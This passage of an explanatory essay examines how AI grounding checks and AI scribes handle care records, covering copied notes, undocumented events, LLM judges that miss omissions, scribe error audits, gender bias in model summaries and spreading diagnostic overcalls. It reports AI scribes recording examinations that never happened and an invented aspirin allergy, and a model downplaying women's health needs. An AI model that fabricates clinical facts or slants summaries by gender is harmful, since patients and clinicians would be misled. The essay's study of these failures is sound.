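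Small detection errors matter because every missed copy looks like a new source. Metales and colleagues' overlap detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. If a detector did equally well on the nine copies in the invented chart, and its errors were independent, it would have a 53% chance of missing at least one. A single miss would raise the apparent probability of the diagnosis from 31% to 64%.

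The same detector caught none of the articles that language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore tried another test, which treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers, dates and quotations are absent from the earlier one. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it detected only 11 of 63 pairs of articles that journalists had written from the same source, because journalists usually add new details.

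Rephrasing a handover causes the same problem. Suppose a night nurse tells the morning team that a patient slept well and had no pain. A day nurse writes "comfortable overnight", and a doctor writes "pain controlled, slept". The entries differ in author, time, note type and wording, and neither was copied, but both depend on what the night nurse said. Software can't detect this from the text unless the writers add "according to the night nurse". Otherwise, someone has to ask them.

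Grouping can also hide a correction. Metales and colleagues point out that a confirmation and a denial may contain the same names. "Pulmonary embolism confirmed" and "pulmonary embolism excluded" share two of their three words, so a loose test could put them in one group. If the check shows the judge only the earliest entry from each group, the judge will see the error without its correction. It is safer to use grouping to count support and leave every entry that disagrees visible.

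When the clues are inconclusive, the cautious choice is to treat the two entries as having one origin unless the later one contains something its writer could not have taken from the earlier one, such as a new measurement or the patient's answer to a new question. This will sometimes discard real corroboration, as with the two nurses who both examined the patient and clicked the same phrase. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument that combining the outputs of several AI systems requires knowing where each output came from and how much the outputs depend on one another.

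### The case for copying

Clinicians have good reasons to copy. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at a US medical centre for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. One senior doctor called copy tools "a survival mechanism". Interviewees said copying kept teams informed and pasting a radiology report avoided the mistakes people make when they restate it. They also admitted forgetting to update copied text, especially on hectic days.

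Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is a rational response to badly designed software. Because each visit or day requires a separate document, information that stays true becomes hard to find unless someone copies it forward. Telephone notes contain little repetition, but they average only 42 new words each, so a doctor would have to open about a dozen to read 500 words. A ban on copying would spread a patient's history over hundreds of short notes like these.

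Most copied text may also be right. Grattan's reviewer compared the copied text in 173 intensive care notes with orders, test results and medication charts. Leaving aside omissions, the reviewer found 201 false or outdated statements, or about 1.2 per note. A typical note contained about 6,300 copied characters. If a statement averages 60 characters, that is about 105 statements, of which roughly 99% would be right. This is an upper estimate, because only one person did the review and many statements, such as examination findings, could not be checked against anything. The reviewer did not assess the typed text, so we cannot tell from this study whether copying made the notes less accurate. Copying may also do little harm to later AI summaries. In a simulation in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), inserting copied text barely affected later summaries,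 although inserting AI-written summaries of the same length made them slightly worse.

Copying is riskiest for facts that change, so an average of 99% is less reassuring than it would be if the errors fell at random. Outdated statements were more common in Grattan's notes when more of the text was copied and when the patient had been in the unit longer. A line about diabetes from 2019 is probably still true, but one of the intensive care notes contained the line "No new imaging", copied from two days before, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. That line may well have been true when it was first written, so a check that dates a claim by its first appearance, rather than by the latest note containing it, would at least show that it was two days old.

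## What the record leaves out

A reader can compare a copied line such as "No new imaging" with the list of X-rays, but when staff write nothing about an event, there is no line to compare. A grounding check can then reject a true statement because nobody wrote it down, or accept a false one because nothing in the record contradicts it.

Suppose a nursing-home resident falls on a Sunday, and the carer who helps her up never records it. On Monday the resident's daughter tells a nurse, who adds "fell on Sunday" to an AI-drafted summary. The check finds no entry about a fall and returns Not Addressed.

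A month later a hospital asks for a summary, and the model writes "no history of falls". Under VeriFact's definitions, this claim should also be labeled Not Addressed, but a lenient judge may treat the lack of any recorded fall as support. If the home's monthly form has a field for the number of falls, a nurse who knows of none will have entered zero, so even a strict judge will find an entry that supports the claim.

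Checking a negative claim also takes a more thorough search. One entry is enough to support "she fell in March", but "she has never fallen" requires that no entry describes a fall, including entries that say "found on floor" or "slid from chair". A check that retrieves 50 entries from a record of several thousand cannot establish that.

### "If it was not documented, it did not happen"

Health workers learn to treat a gap in the record as a sign that care was not given. A nursing textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University tells students that their notes must be complete, "or it will be presumed that care was not provided". A South African nurse manager quoted in *Experiences of operational managers regarding record keeping by new professional nurses* said that even a hundred things count as not done if the nurse wrote none of them down.

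The rule makes sense for payment. Palmetto GBA's *Lack of Documentation Affects Provider Reimbursement* (2022), a notice from a Medicare contractor, calls it the "Golden Rule" and explains that without documentation, reviewers cannot know what services a patient received. It adds, "You are paid for what you document, not what you did", which implies that the two can differ. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who could have written the note. It also gets staff to write things down while they remember them. One nurse interviewed for *Voices From the Frontline* admitted that, with a heavy workload, they might forget whether they had increased an infusion's rate.

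Lawyers took the rule further. *If It Was Not Charted, It Was Not Done* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2007) describes how they came to use missing entries as "negative evidence" that staff had neglected a patient. In *Documentation Myths In Litigation*, Small (2009) argues that charts are a poor indicator of care and that courts should not use them as evidence of it. That goes too far, because a missing entry is some evidence of missed care when staff would normally have written one.

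US rules of evidence fall between these two positions. According to UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records*, North Carolina courts can accept a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen if the organisation regularly recorded such things and nothing suggests that the record is untrustworthy. *Absence Of Business Records* cites a 1969 case involving the car rental company Hertz, in which the court reasoned that a log designed to record every transaction would have included the one in question. A rental company has good reason to record every rental because it wants to be paid and to get the car back. A carer has less reason to record a fall that no colleague saw, because doing so means filling in a form and perhaps answering awkward questions.

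England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman was similarly cautious in a case where some of a man's home-care records were missing, reported in its *New adult social care complaint decisions*. It found that this "creates uncertainty about the care provided", and concluded from the surviving records that his care had not always followed his support plan. The ombudsman weighs all the relevant evidence and decides what probably happened, according to the decision *Lancashire County Council (25 006 947)*.

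As a rule of inference, "not documented, not done" fails because staff do much that they never record. Forms have no field for some kinds of care. *Patterns of communicating care and caring in the intensive care unit* cites research in which nurses rarely documented touching patients to comfort them or the effect it had. Staff also leave out care that does have a place in the notes. The doctors who recorded 31% of the smoking advice they gave almost never recorded advice they had not given. If such doctors give smoking advice in half of visits, there is still a 41% chance that they gave it in a visit whose note doesn't mention smoking.

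If managers punish staff for gaps in the record, some staff will sign for checks they didn't do. This makes signatures less reliable as evidence of care, although an empty box becomes a more reliable sign that care was missed.

### What silence is worth

The effect of silence on a probability depends on two numbers. If *b* is the share of people who had the event and *u* is the share of events that staff fail to record, then:

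P(event | no entry) = *bu* / (*bu* + 1 − *b*)

The formula assumes that nobody records an event that did not happen. Suppose that 5% of residents have a serious fall in a year and that staff leave 43% of these falls unrecorded, the share missing from US nursing homes' assessment forms. Of 1,000 residents, 50 fall, and about 22 of them have no entry. The 950 who did not fall have no entry either. A resident with no recorded fall therefore has about a 2.2% chance of having had one.

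| Share of falls that staff leave unrecorded | Chance of a fall despite no entry, if 5% of residents fall | The same, if 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 43% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18.4% |

If 5% of residents have a serious fall and the records miss 43% of those falls, "no serious falls" is right about 98% of the time when the record shows none. Most of that accuracy comes from the rarity of serious falls, since the statement would be right 95% of the time if the home kept no records at all. Among frail residents, of whom perhaps 20% have a serious fall, there is still nearly a one in ten chance that a resident with no recorded fall has had one, and these are the residents whose falls a doctor most needs to know about.

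The 43% applies to a single form, so searching the accident book as well should help, but how much depends on why entries are missing. Suppose the accident book omits 40% of serious falls. If its gaps are unrelated to the form's, only about 17% of falls are missing from both, and finding no fall in either record lowers the probability of a serious fall to 0.9%. But if a carer tells nobody about a fall, it will be missing from both. If every fall missing from the accident book is also missing from the form, the probability is still 2.1%, so the second search adds almost nothing.

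### Doctors' summaries that mostly lack support

Rejecting true statements may be the more common error when a check examines text written by someone who knows the patient. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) measured how much of doctors' discharge summaries a reader could find in the earlier notes. They took 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, the collection VeriFact's developers used, and had two language models write summaries from the notes. Another model split the doctors' and the models' summaries into single facts and looked for text in the notes that fully supported each one.

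| Author of the summaries | Facts | Facts with identified support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 33,522 | 6,301 | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3, a general model | 10,417 | 6,814 | 65.4% |
| Med42, a medical model | 11,900 | 7,560 | 63.5% |

The doctors included nearly as many supported facts as the models did. Their percentage is low because they also included roughly 136 other facts per patient, compared with about 18 for Llama and 22 for Med42.

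Dua and colleagues stress that a fact without identified support is not necessarily wrong. In a discharge summary, the author tells the next doctor what should happen as well as what has happened, and may be deciding on follow-up while writing. The author also knew things that the notes left out, as did the clinicians who wrote summaries in VeriFact's test, and the study did not include separate test results or medication orders. The judge also marked a fact as unsupported if even one detail was missing.

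The models could process only a limited amount of text, so the study cut off the later notes in 86 admissions. This does not explain the doctors' low figure, because it was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted. Mistakes by the judge don't seem to explain it either. Clinicians agreed with 19 of the 20 support verdicts they reviewed. A second model agreed with 88% of a larger sample, and even if it was right every time it disagreed with the judge, the doctors' share would rise only to about 28%.

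The same verdict means something different for the two models, because they had only the notes. When they wrote something the notes did not fully support, they had inferred it, altered a detail or invented it, or the judge had missed the support. A hospital that ranked summaries by their share of supported facts would rank the models' summaries far above its doctors'.

### Why AI judges miss omissions

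A grounding check examines only what a summary contains, so a developer might also ask the judge to look for gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the team designed one of the two methods that did best. The team has released its test data, prompts and verdicts from the main experiments.

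The test required notes that were known to be complete. Fox and colleagues started with 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of mock consultations, and had a model compare each note with its transcript. All 98 differed from the transcript in at least one way that could affect how a reader understood or treated the patient. The British notes averaged 10.7 of these discrepancies each and the American notes 7.1. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. In another kind of discrepancy, a note gave a definite diagnosis when the doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion".

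The figure of 98 out of 98 comes from one strict model, and the British notes were meant to be brief. Many colleagues would accept a short note that leaves out some of the conversation, as Heath found with family doctors' cards. But a developer who used these notes as the correct answers would penalise an AI system for including facts that the clinician left out.

The team therefore extracted a list of facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made damaged copies of the repaired notes. In the main test, 293 copies had lost a fact and 202 contained an added or altered one. A judge model received the transcript and a note, and the main measure was how often it rated the damaged copy below the clean one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

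Eight versions of an ordinary judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A judge can check an added statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement in the note to check. Telling one judge to report omissions raised its score only from 0.51 to 0.56. A judge from a second model family also showed this gap.

Listing the expected facts first worked better. In the team's own method, one model lists what the transcript establishes without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items and grades the rest by clinical importance. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. The other successful method puts similar instructions in a single prompt, written by an automated search, and gives the model more room to reason.

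| Method | Score on added or altered facts | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then check in separate steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps cost about 45 cents per note and identify the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The single prompt costs about 5 cents and returns only a score. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, the judge made up only about a third of the difference. Most of the improvement came from requiring an answer on every fact.

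Even so, both methods miss most omissions, so a lack of flags is weak evidence that a note is complete. If 30% of notes have an omission of the kind tested, a note that the separate steps do not flag still has a 25% chance of having one. Both methods did especially badly when a note had stated a fact twice and lost only the main statement. The separate steps flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These notes still contained the fact, but usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

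The separate steps resemble the way the team built the test, which may have favoured them. Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler list-based method with its own prompts did about as well at telling damaged notes from clean ones. A physician who did not know which method had produced which judgement agreed with the separate steps in all ten disagreements reviewed, but that physician was one of the paper's authors. The thresholds did not carry over to real notes. The two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which a companion audit of AI scribes had found no fault.

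People may not share the ordinary judges' weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

A transcript contains everything said in the consultation, so a list drawn from it can reveal gaps in the note. A care record contains only what someone wrote down, so checking a summary against it can't reveal events missing from the record itself, such as the fall in the bathroom.

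### Two summaries of the same person

In Dua and colleagues' study, the models' summaries left out different facts from the doctors' summaries. Of the 6,301 supported facts in the doctors' summaries, Llama's contained 2,091, about a third. Llama's summaries also included 3,574 supported facts that the doctors had left out. A grounding check would pass all 3,574, however trivial.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) shows how this kind of selection can mislead. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London council's records and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. He kept only pairs that matched in number of sentences and words per sentence, apart from gendered words. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Because the facts in each pair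 were the same, a consistent difference between the summaries of men and women had to come from the model.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women in topics or words. Google's Gemma used 8% more mental health terms and 5% more physical health terms for men. Gemma described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times, and called men's situations or medical histories "complex" more often. In one pair, the man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

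Both descriptions follow from the same record, so a grounding check should pass both. But a social worker deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man. Some other differences could lower a faithfulness score. One man was "unable to receive chemotherapy", whereas for the matching woman chemotherapy was "not recommended", and the record may support only one of these. But the models rarely invented diagnoses. Rickman checked 54 medical terms across all the summaries and found 18 cases where a model had added one that was not in the original, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries.

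The study used short texts from one council, and the models date from 2019 and 2024, so current models may behave differently. Rickman did not test whether social workers make different decisions after reading such summaries. Councils still can't assume their own software is free of the problem. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, and it is unclear which models they use. A council could repeat the test on its own product by swapping the gender in a sample of records and comparing the two sets of summaries. Checking each summary separately against its record would not reveal the difference, since both could score 100%.

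## Records written by AI and read by AI

People wrote the care descriptions in Rickman's test, but many hospitals and councils now use AI scribes to draft their notes. *Beyond AI Scribes* (Akula, 2026) reports that 1,744 US hospitals had such a tool by mid-2025, nearly two-thirds of the hospitals that use Epic's record system. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 UK local authorities were using a single AI scribe product in 2025.

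AI is also starting to read the records. In November 2026, the British government published guidance to spread AI in social care. The announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), promotes AI for summarising case notes and searching case histories. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the UK's lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches an AI-written summary to every referral. According to *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026), the service handles about 1,200 cases a month this way and has published no accuracy figure.

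### How a scribe's error becomes a source

In an invented example, a family doctor phones Mr Shah in March about a rash. He says it is red and raised, and she says she would normally look at it but can't over the phone. An AI scribe drafts a note with the line "Examination: red, raised rash on left forearm", and the doctor, who has another patient waiting, signs it. In September the rash has spread, and a hospital asks an AI system to summarise Mr Shah's record. The summary includes the claim "his family doctor examined the rash in March", and the hospital doctor repeats this in a letter.

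| Source for the check | What the source contains | Verdict on "his doctor examined the rash" |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the call | "I'd normally have a look, but I can't over the phone" | Not Supported |
| Signed note | "Examination: red, raised rash on left forearm" | Supported |
| Signed note and hospital letter | The same examination, twice | Supported, apparently by two doctors |

A check against the recording would have caught the error in March. By September, the check can only be made against the record, which now contains the error. Mr Shah may have described the rash accurately, but the hospital doctor will think a colleague saw it, and may judge how much it has changed on that basis.

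*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how AI scribes work, explains that the software may transcribe every word correctly and still assign a sentence to the wrong speaker. The note can then record a doctor's question as something the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. The review adds that fluent text may discourage the close checking needed to find such errors.

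### One note in three

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), by the team that tested AI judges on omissions, is the largest published audit of what scribes get wrong on identical consultations. The team ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations: 57 British primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated American clinic visits, and 40 scenarios the team wrote. One product wrote two notes per consultation in different formats, so the audit covered 565 notes.

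A model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. This review upheld 618 errors, in 177 notes (31.3%).

Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations. The audit found this in ten consultations whose transcripts show that no examination took place. In one, as with Mr Shah, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note described the rash under physical examination. Fox and colleagues give no rate for this error because they did not know how many of the other consultations were by telephone.

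Other errors could also mislead a later reader:

- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, a drug that doctors give for suspected heart attacks.
- A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose.
- A patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, and the note recorded it as done that day.
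- A clinician proposed a thumb splint and changed to a wrist brace in the next breath, and the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

The products had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic might supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%. Leaving out the team's own scenarios would raise the share to about 37%, so those scenarios did not inflate the result.

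The reviewers' instructions affected the result far more. Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of 115 notes again, using the same candidate errors but different standards.

| Reviewer | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
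| Stricter model, told to keep anything worth correcting before signing | 79.0% | 96.5% |

"One note in three" therefore reflects a strict standard, and a hospital comparing it with a supplier's error rate would need to know what standard the supplier used. Human reviewers tended to accept the errors they were shown. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12, but between them they also accepted all 13 of the proposed errors they saw that the models had rejected. They may have been right each time, or may have tended to agree with anything presented as an error.

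The authors sell evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in buyers worrying about errors like these. They did not use their own products to measure the errors, and they have released their prompts, verdicts and evidence from the transcripts. Outsiders can repeat the method but cannot recheck these notes, because the authors have not released the scribes' notes or named the scribe products.

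### What the person signing catches

The audit counted errors in drafts but did not test how many a professional would correct in review before signing. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues explain that the regulator's decision rests on that review. The National Health Service (NHS) uses 27 scribes, none regulated as a medical device, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

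The best account of signing in practice comes from a study of social work that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published in February 2026. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). Imogen Parker, the institute's associate director, writes that the social workers were "overwhelmingly enthusiastic". Many said the tools freed time for the people they support.

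The interviewees also told the researchers about serious errors they had caught, from "gibberish" around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. A false report like this could change how a council treats a family for years, and a grounding check against the case file would mark it as supported. Some checked the AI's work for a few minutes and others for hours. Parker adds that low-level gender bias may be harder for them to spot than a plainly false statement.

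These interviews cannot give an error rate, because staff could describe only the mistakes they had noticed. A false report of suicidal thoughts that nobody noticed would still be in someone's file. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* was also not designed to count errors. It examines why councils adopt the tools, how social workers use them and how councils evaluate them.

A few minutes is enough to read a summary, but seldom enough to compare it with the conversation. At 150 words a minute, a half-hour conversation produces a transcript of 4,500 words, which takes about 18 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, an AI tool piloted at Swindon council cut the average assessment conversation to 30 minutes and the write-up from four hours to an hour and a half. If those savings are real, reading the whole transcript would take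 about an eighth of the time saved on the write-up. Parker argues that councils should protect some of the saved time for checking rather than treat it all as efficiency savings, and one team leader told the institute that the time savings could lead to bigger caseloads.

How carefully people check drafts before signing them makes a large difference to later summaries. If 31.3% of drafts contain an error and the people signing fully correct a third of those, about 21% of signed notes will still be faulty. If errors occur independently across notes, an AI summary based on ten such notes would then have about a 90% chance of drawing on at least one faulty note. If the people signing corrected nine in ten faulty drafts, the chance would be 27%. No published figure shows which correction rate is closer to ordinary practice.

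The person who signs a record is already responsible for it. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI-generated case notes. The notes may also reach a court. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription tools is affecting "the integrity of written documents", with significant risks for family justice.

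### A possible diagnosis that spreads

An AI scribe can add a possibility that sounds reasonable, as well as something impossible like an examination by telephone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinician who mentions a cancer recurrence only because the patient keeps asking, and writes that it is unlikely. An AI system may take this to mean that doctors are seriously considering a recurrence. Liu and colleagues call such an unsupported possibility a "diagnostic overcall", and they tested whether a second AI system would pass it on.

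The researchers used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. For each test, they chose a diagnosis that was absent from the patient's record. To make a control version of the record, a model reworded a passage in one of the notes without changing its meaning. To make the altered version, it added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as an open possibility, so the two versions differed only in that addition. A second model, the reader, wrote a summary of the hospital stay from each version. The researchers counted the diagnosis as carried over if it appeared in the summary of the altered version but not in the summary of the control.

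Some of the added diagnoses were related to the patient's main illness, meaning that the two often occur together in hospital codes, while the unrelated ones rarely occur with it. The main reader, a version of Google's Gemma 4, carried over 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Five other readers carried over between 5.8% and 31.2% of the related diagnoses and between 2.5% and 23.9% of the unrelated ones. When a different model wrote the additions, the main reader's figures fell to 10.2% and 8.3%, apparently because those additions were shorter.

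The readers turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of cases. But standard summary-quality scores did not detectably change, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not have noticed the additions. A grounding check would not catch them either, because the altered note supports the claim that doctors were considering the diagnosis.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. The clinician agreed with the automated verdict on carry-over in 22 pairs, but judged only 14 of the 24 additions to be genuine errors, meaning open possibilities that the record did not support. The other ten were diagnoses that were absent from the record but not unreasonable to consider, so the 24.6% and 16.1% include some additions that would have done no harm. Seven of the 14 genuine errors reached the summary, and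 the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

The experiment used artificial additions to records that predate language models, and fairly small models that the team could run on its own computers. It shows that an overcall can spread, but it did not measure how often scribes write overcalls, which also helps determine how many patients are affected.

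The researchers also investigated why inserted AI summaries, unlike copied text, made later summaries slightly worse. They had a model reword copied human notes without changing their content, and the reworded notes did no measurable harm. The damage therefore came from the content of the AI summaries, so software that only recognised AI-style wording would flag harmless notes along with harmful ones.

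### The case for scribes

The notes people write themselves are a low standard to compare AI notes against. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes by clinicians and found that all of them differed materially from their transcripts. Berdahl's observers could confirm only about half of the recorded examinations. Parker accepts that a scribe, used responsibly, may do at least as well as a stretched social worker. Scribes may also record more of what patients say. *AI hears more but does less in primary care* describes a study of more than 20,000 annual check-ups in which notes made with a scribe contained more detail about psychiatric symptoms, but the check-ups with a scribe were less likely to lead to action.

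It is less clear that AI scribes now make fewer errors than human note-takers. *One note in three* did not compare AI notes with human notes, but it reviews earlier studies that did. A supplier's own study found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same consultations. Another study compared 11 scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, and raters who did not know each note's author scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality.

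The better argument for scribes is that they create a second account of the event. There is no recording of the carer's night in the nursing home, but a hospital with a scribe has a transcript of what doctor and patient said, and sometimes the audio. Staff did not write the transcript to satisfy an insurer or an inspector, even if the finished note later supports a higher bill. An auditor can use it to look for both false entries and omissions, although automated judges are much worse at finding omissions. Such an audit is also cheap. The *One note in three* audit cost about $530 in model fees, or less than a dollar per note, whereas Berdahl's team had to put observers in the room.

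*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes using these transcripts for clinical audit. It calls for word-for-word transcripts that identify each speaker and give times, and for their error rates to be measured and reported. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues that keeping patients' accounts in their own words is also fairer, because the accounts are then harder to ignore or play down. In the invented case of Ms Reed, a recording of her call with the support worker could show whether she had explained that she was viewing a flat, so a court would not have to rely on the words "failed to engage".

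Software also wrote the transcript, so the transcript may contain the wrong drug name. A check against the transcript alone would then pass the same wrong name in the note. The audio is better evidence, but it doesn't capture silent examinations and can't show whether a statement was true. In the aspirin case, the recording shows that the note had no basis for reporting an allergy, but it doesn't show whether the patient has one.

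### How long recordings last

Most of this evidence seems to disappear within weeks. UC Davis Health (2025) says the recording "disappears within 10 days", and UCSF Health tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's account of an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that most US institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio from the supplier. But the product described in Athelas' *Scribe retention policy* keeps everything unless the customer sets a retention period of one day or more.

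NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises that organisations could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary as accurate, unless they need the material to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Its suggested wording for patients includes a promise to delete the recording after checking the notes.

These periods are too short for many of the people who might need the recording. Mr Shah's hospital doctor wanted to know in September what had happened in March. A hospital that audits every quarter, sampling notes evenly from the past 90 days, would have recordings for at most a third of the sampled notes if it deletes recordings after 30 days, a ninth if it deletes them after 10, and none if it deletes them at signing. Yet NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells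 organisations to audit their clinical documentation continually. They can check notes against the audio only if they do so before deletion or use the exception for monitoring.

Organisations have real reasons to delete recordings and transcripts. Recordings contain intimate details that hackers could steal, and data protection law discourages keeping more than necessary. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* also points out that a transcript that differs from the signed note could be used against a clinician in court. This reason is awkward because the difference could also show that the note is wrong. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* adds that patients mention relatives and friends who never agreed to the recording.

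Patients' rights to the recording and transcript of an appointment depend partly on when they ask. In the US, a recording or transcript may or may not be part of the record that a patient can ask to see, according to McDermott's *All about AI scribes FAQs for health systems and providers*. In England, patients can request both, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion when they do. But if a patient first reads the note a week after the appointment and finds that it describes an examination that never happened, the recording may already have been deleted.

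## Designing a check that allows for the record's purpose

Once a hospital has deleted the recording of a consultation, a grounding check has only the record to work with. The check can still do more than compare texts if its designers build in what they know about how staff produce each type of entry. The design takes six steps:

1. Sort the claims by kind.
2. Attach provenance to every retrieved entry.
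3. Ask whether the person or organisation being judged controls the source.
4. Look for an independent source where a mistake would matter.
5. Word the output to match the evidence.
6. Report support and source reliability as two separate results.

### Sorting claims and attaching provenance

The software that splits a summary into claims can also label each one as something a worker saw or did, something a person said, a judgement or a decision. In the nursing home's night log, "fluids offered hourly" describes what staff did, while "resident settled" is a judgement. The label helps a reviewer decide what other evidence to look for, because a nurse can measure the water left in a jug but can only ask the carer what "settled" meant. The software should keep words such as "thinks" and "reports" attached to the claim. When it is unclear which label applies, it is safer to attribute the claim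 to whoever made it.

Each retrieved entry should be labelled with who wrote it, who it was written for, how long after the event it was written, what incentives the writer had, and what might contradict it. Record software can usually supply the author's role, when the entry was saved, and any link to a template or an earlier note. The incentives have to come from a table that staff help to write, with a row for each type of entry. Where nobody knows the answer, the field should read "unknown", since a model may fill a blank with a guess. Entries that share an origin should count as one piece of evidence.

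Designers must also decide how much of this to show the model that judges support. The model needs dates to tell an old entry from a current one. A separate step is a better place to consider incentives, so that the model checking whether the log contains "hourly" doesn't also have to judge whether to believe the carer.

### What courts ask about routine records

Judges have long had to decide when to rely on a document whose author is not in court. Lawyers call a statement hearsay if it was made outside court and someone offers it as proof of what it asserts. US courts generally exclude hearsay, partly because nobody can cross-examine the author, but they make an exception for routine business records. Without this exception, large organisations would struggle to prove much in court. Before it was widened, prosecutors in one criminal case could not use a bank's books because the bank had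 18 bookkeepers and nobody could identify who had made the entries.

A convenient record can still be unreliable, though. *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), a ruling by the US federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, quotes the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore's three reasons for trusting routine entries. Regular record-keeping builds habits of accuracy, the people who deal with the business are likely to notice a mistake, and an employee who makes one risks the employer's censure. Only the first reason applies to the night log, and even then the habit may be one of writing the same phrase every night. Nobody counts the drinks, and a manager is more likely to reprimand a carer for leaving a box empty than for filling it in inaccurately. The medication chart is better protected against mistakes because anyone can count the tablets.

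The case began on Christmas Day 1940, when a train hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts, injuring the car's driver and killing his wife. He sued the railway, alleging that the train had not sounded a bell or whistle and had no proper headlight. Two days after the accident, a railway official interviewed the train's driver and took a signed statement. The train's driver died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record because it took such statements regularly.

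The trial judge refused to admit the statement, and two higher courts agreed. The Second Circuit focused on motive, calling the statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". It compared such reports to those sailors file after a disaster, which an older ruling described as ones where "the waves are almost always mountain high, the winds never less than a hurricane". In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court focused on purpose. Payrolls and bills of lading help to run a railway, but an accident report's "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading". If regularity were enough, any company could get its own account of an accident into evidence by routinely collecting such accounts.

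To judge an entry's purpose, a designer can ask whether staff would still keep it if no inspector, insurer or court could ever see it. They would certainly note when a resident last had morphine, because the next nurse needs to know. They would probably not collect signed statements for the home's solicitor after a fall. The night log is harder to classify because it both informs the morning shift and helps the home defend itself.

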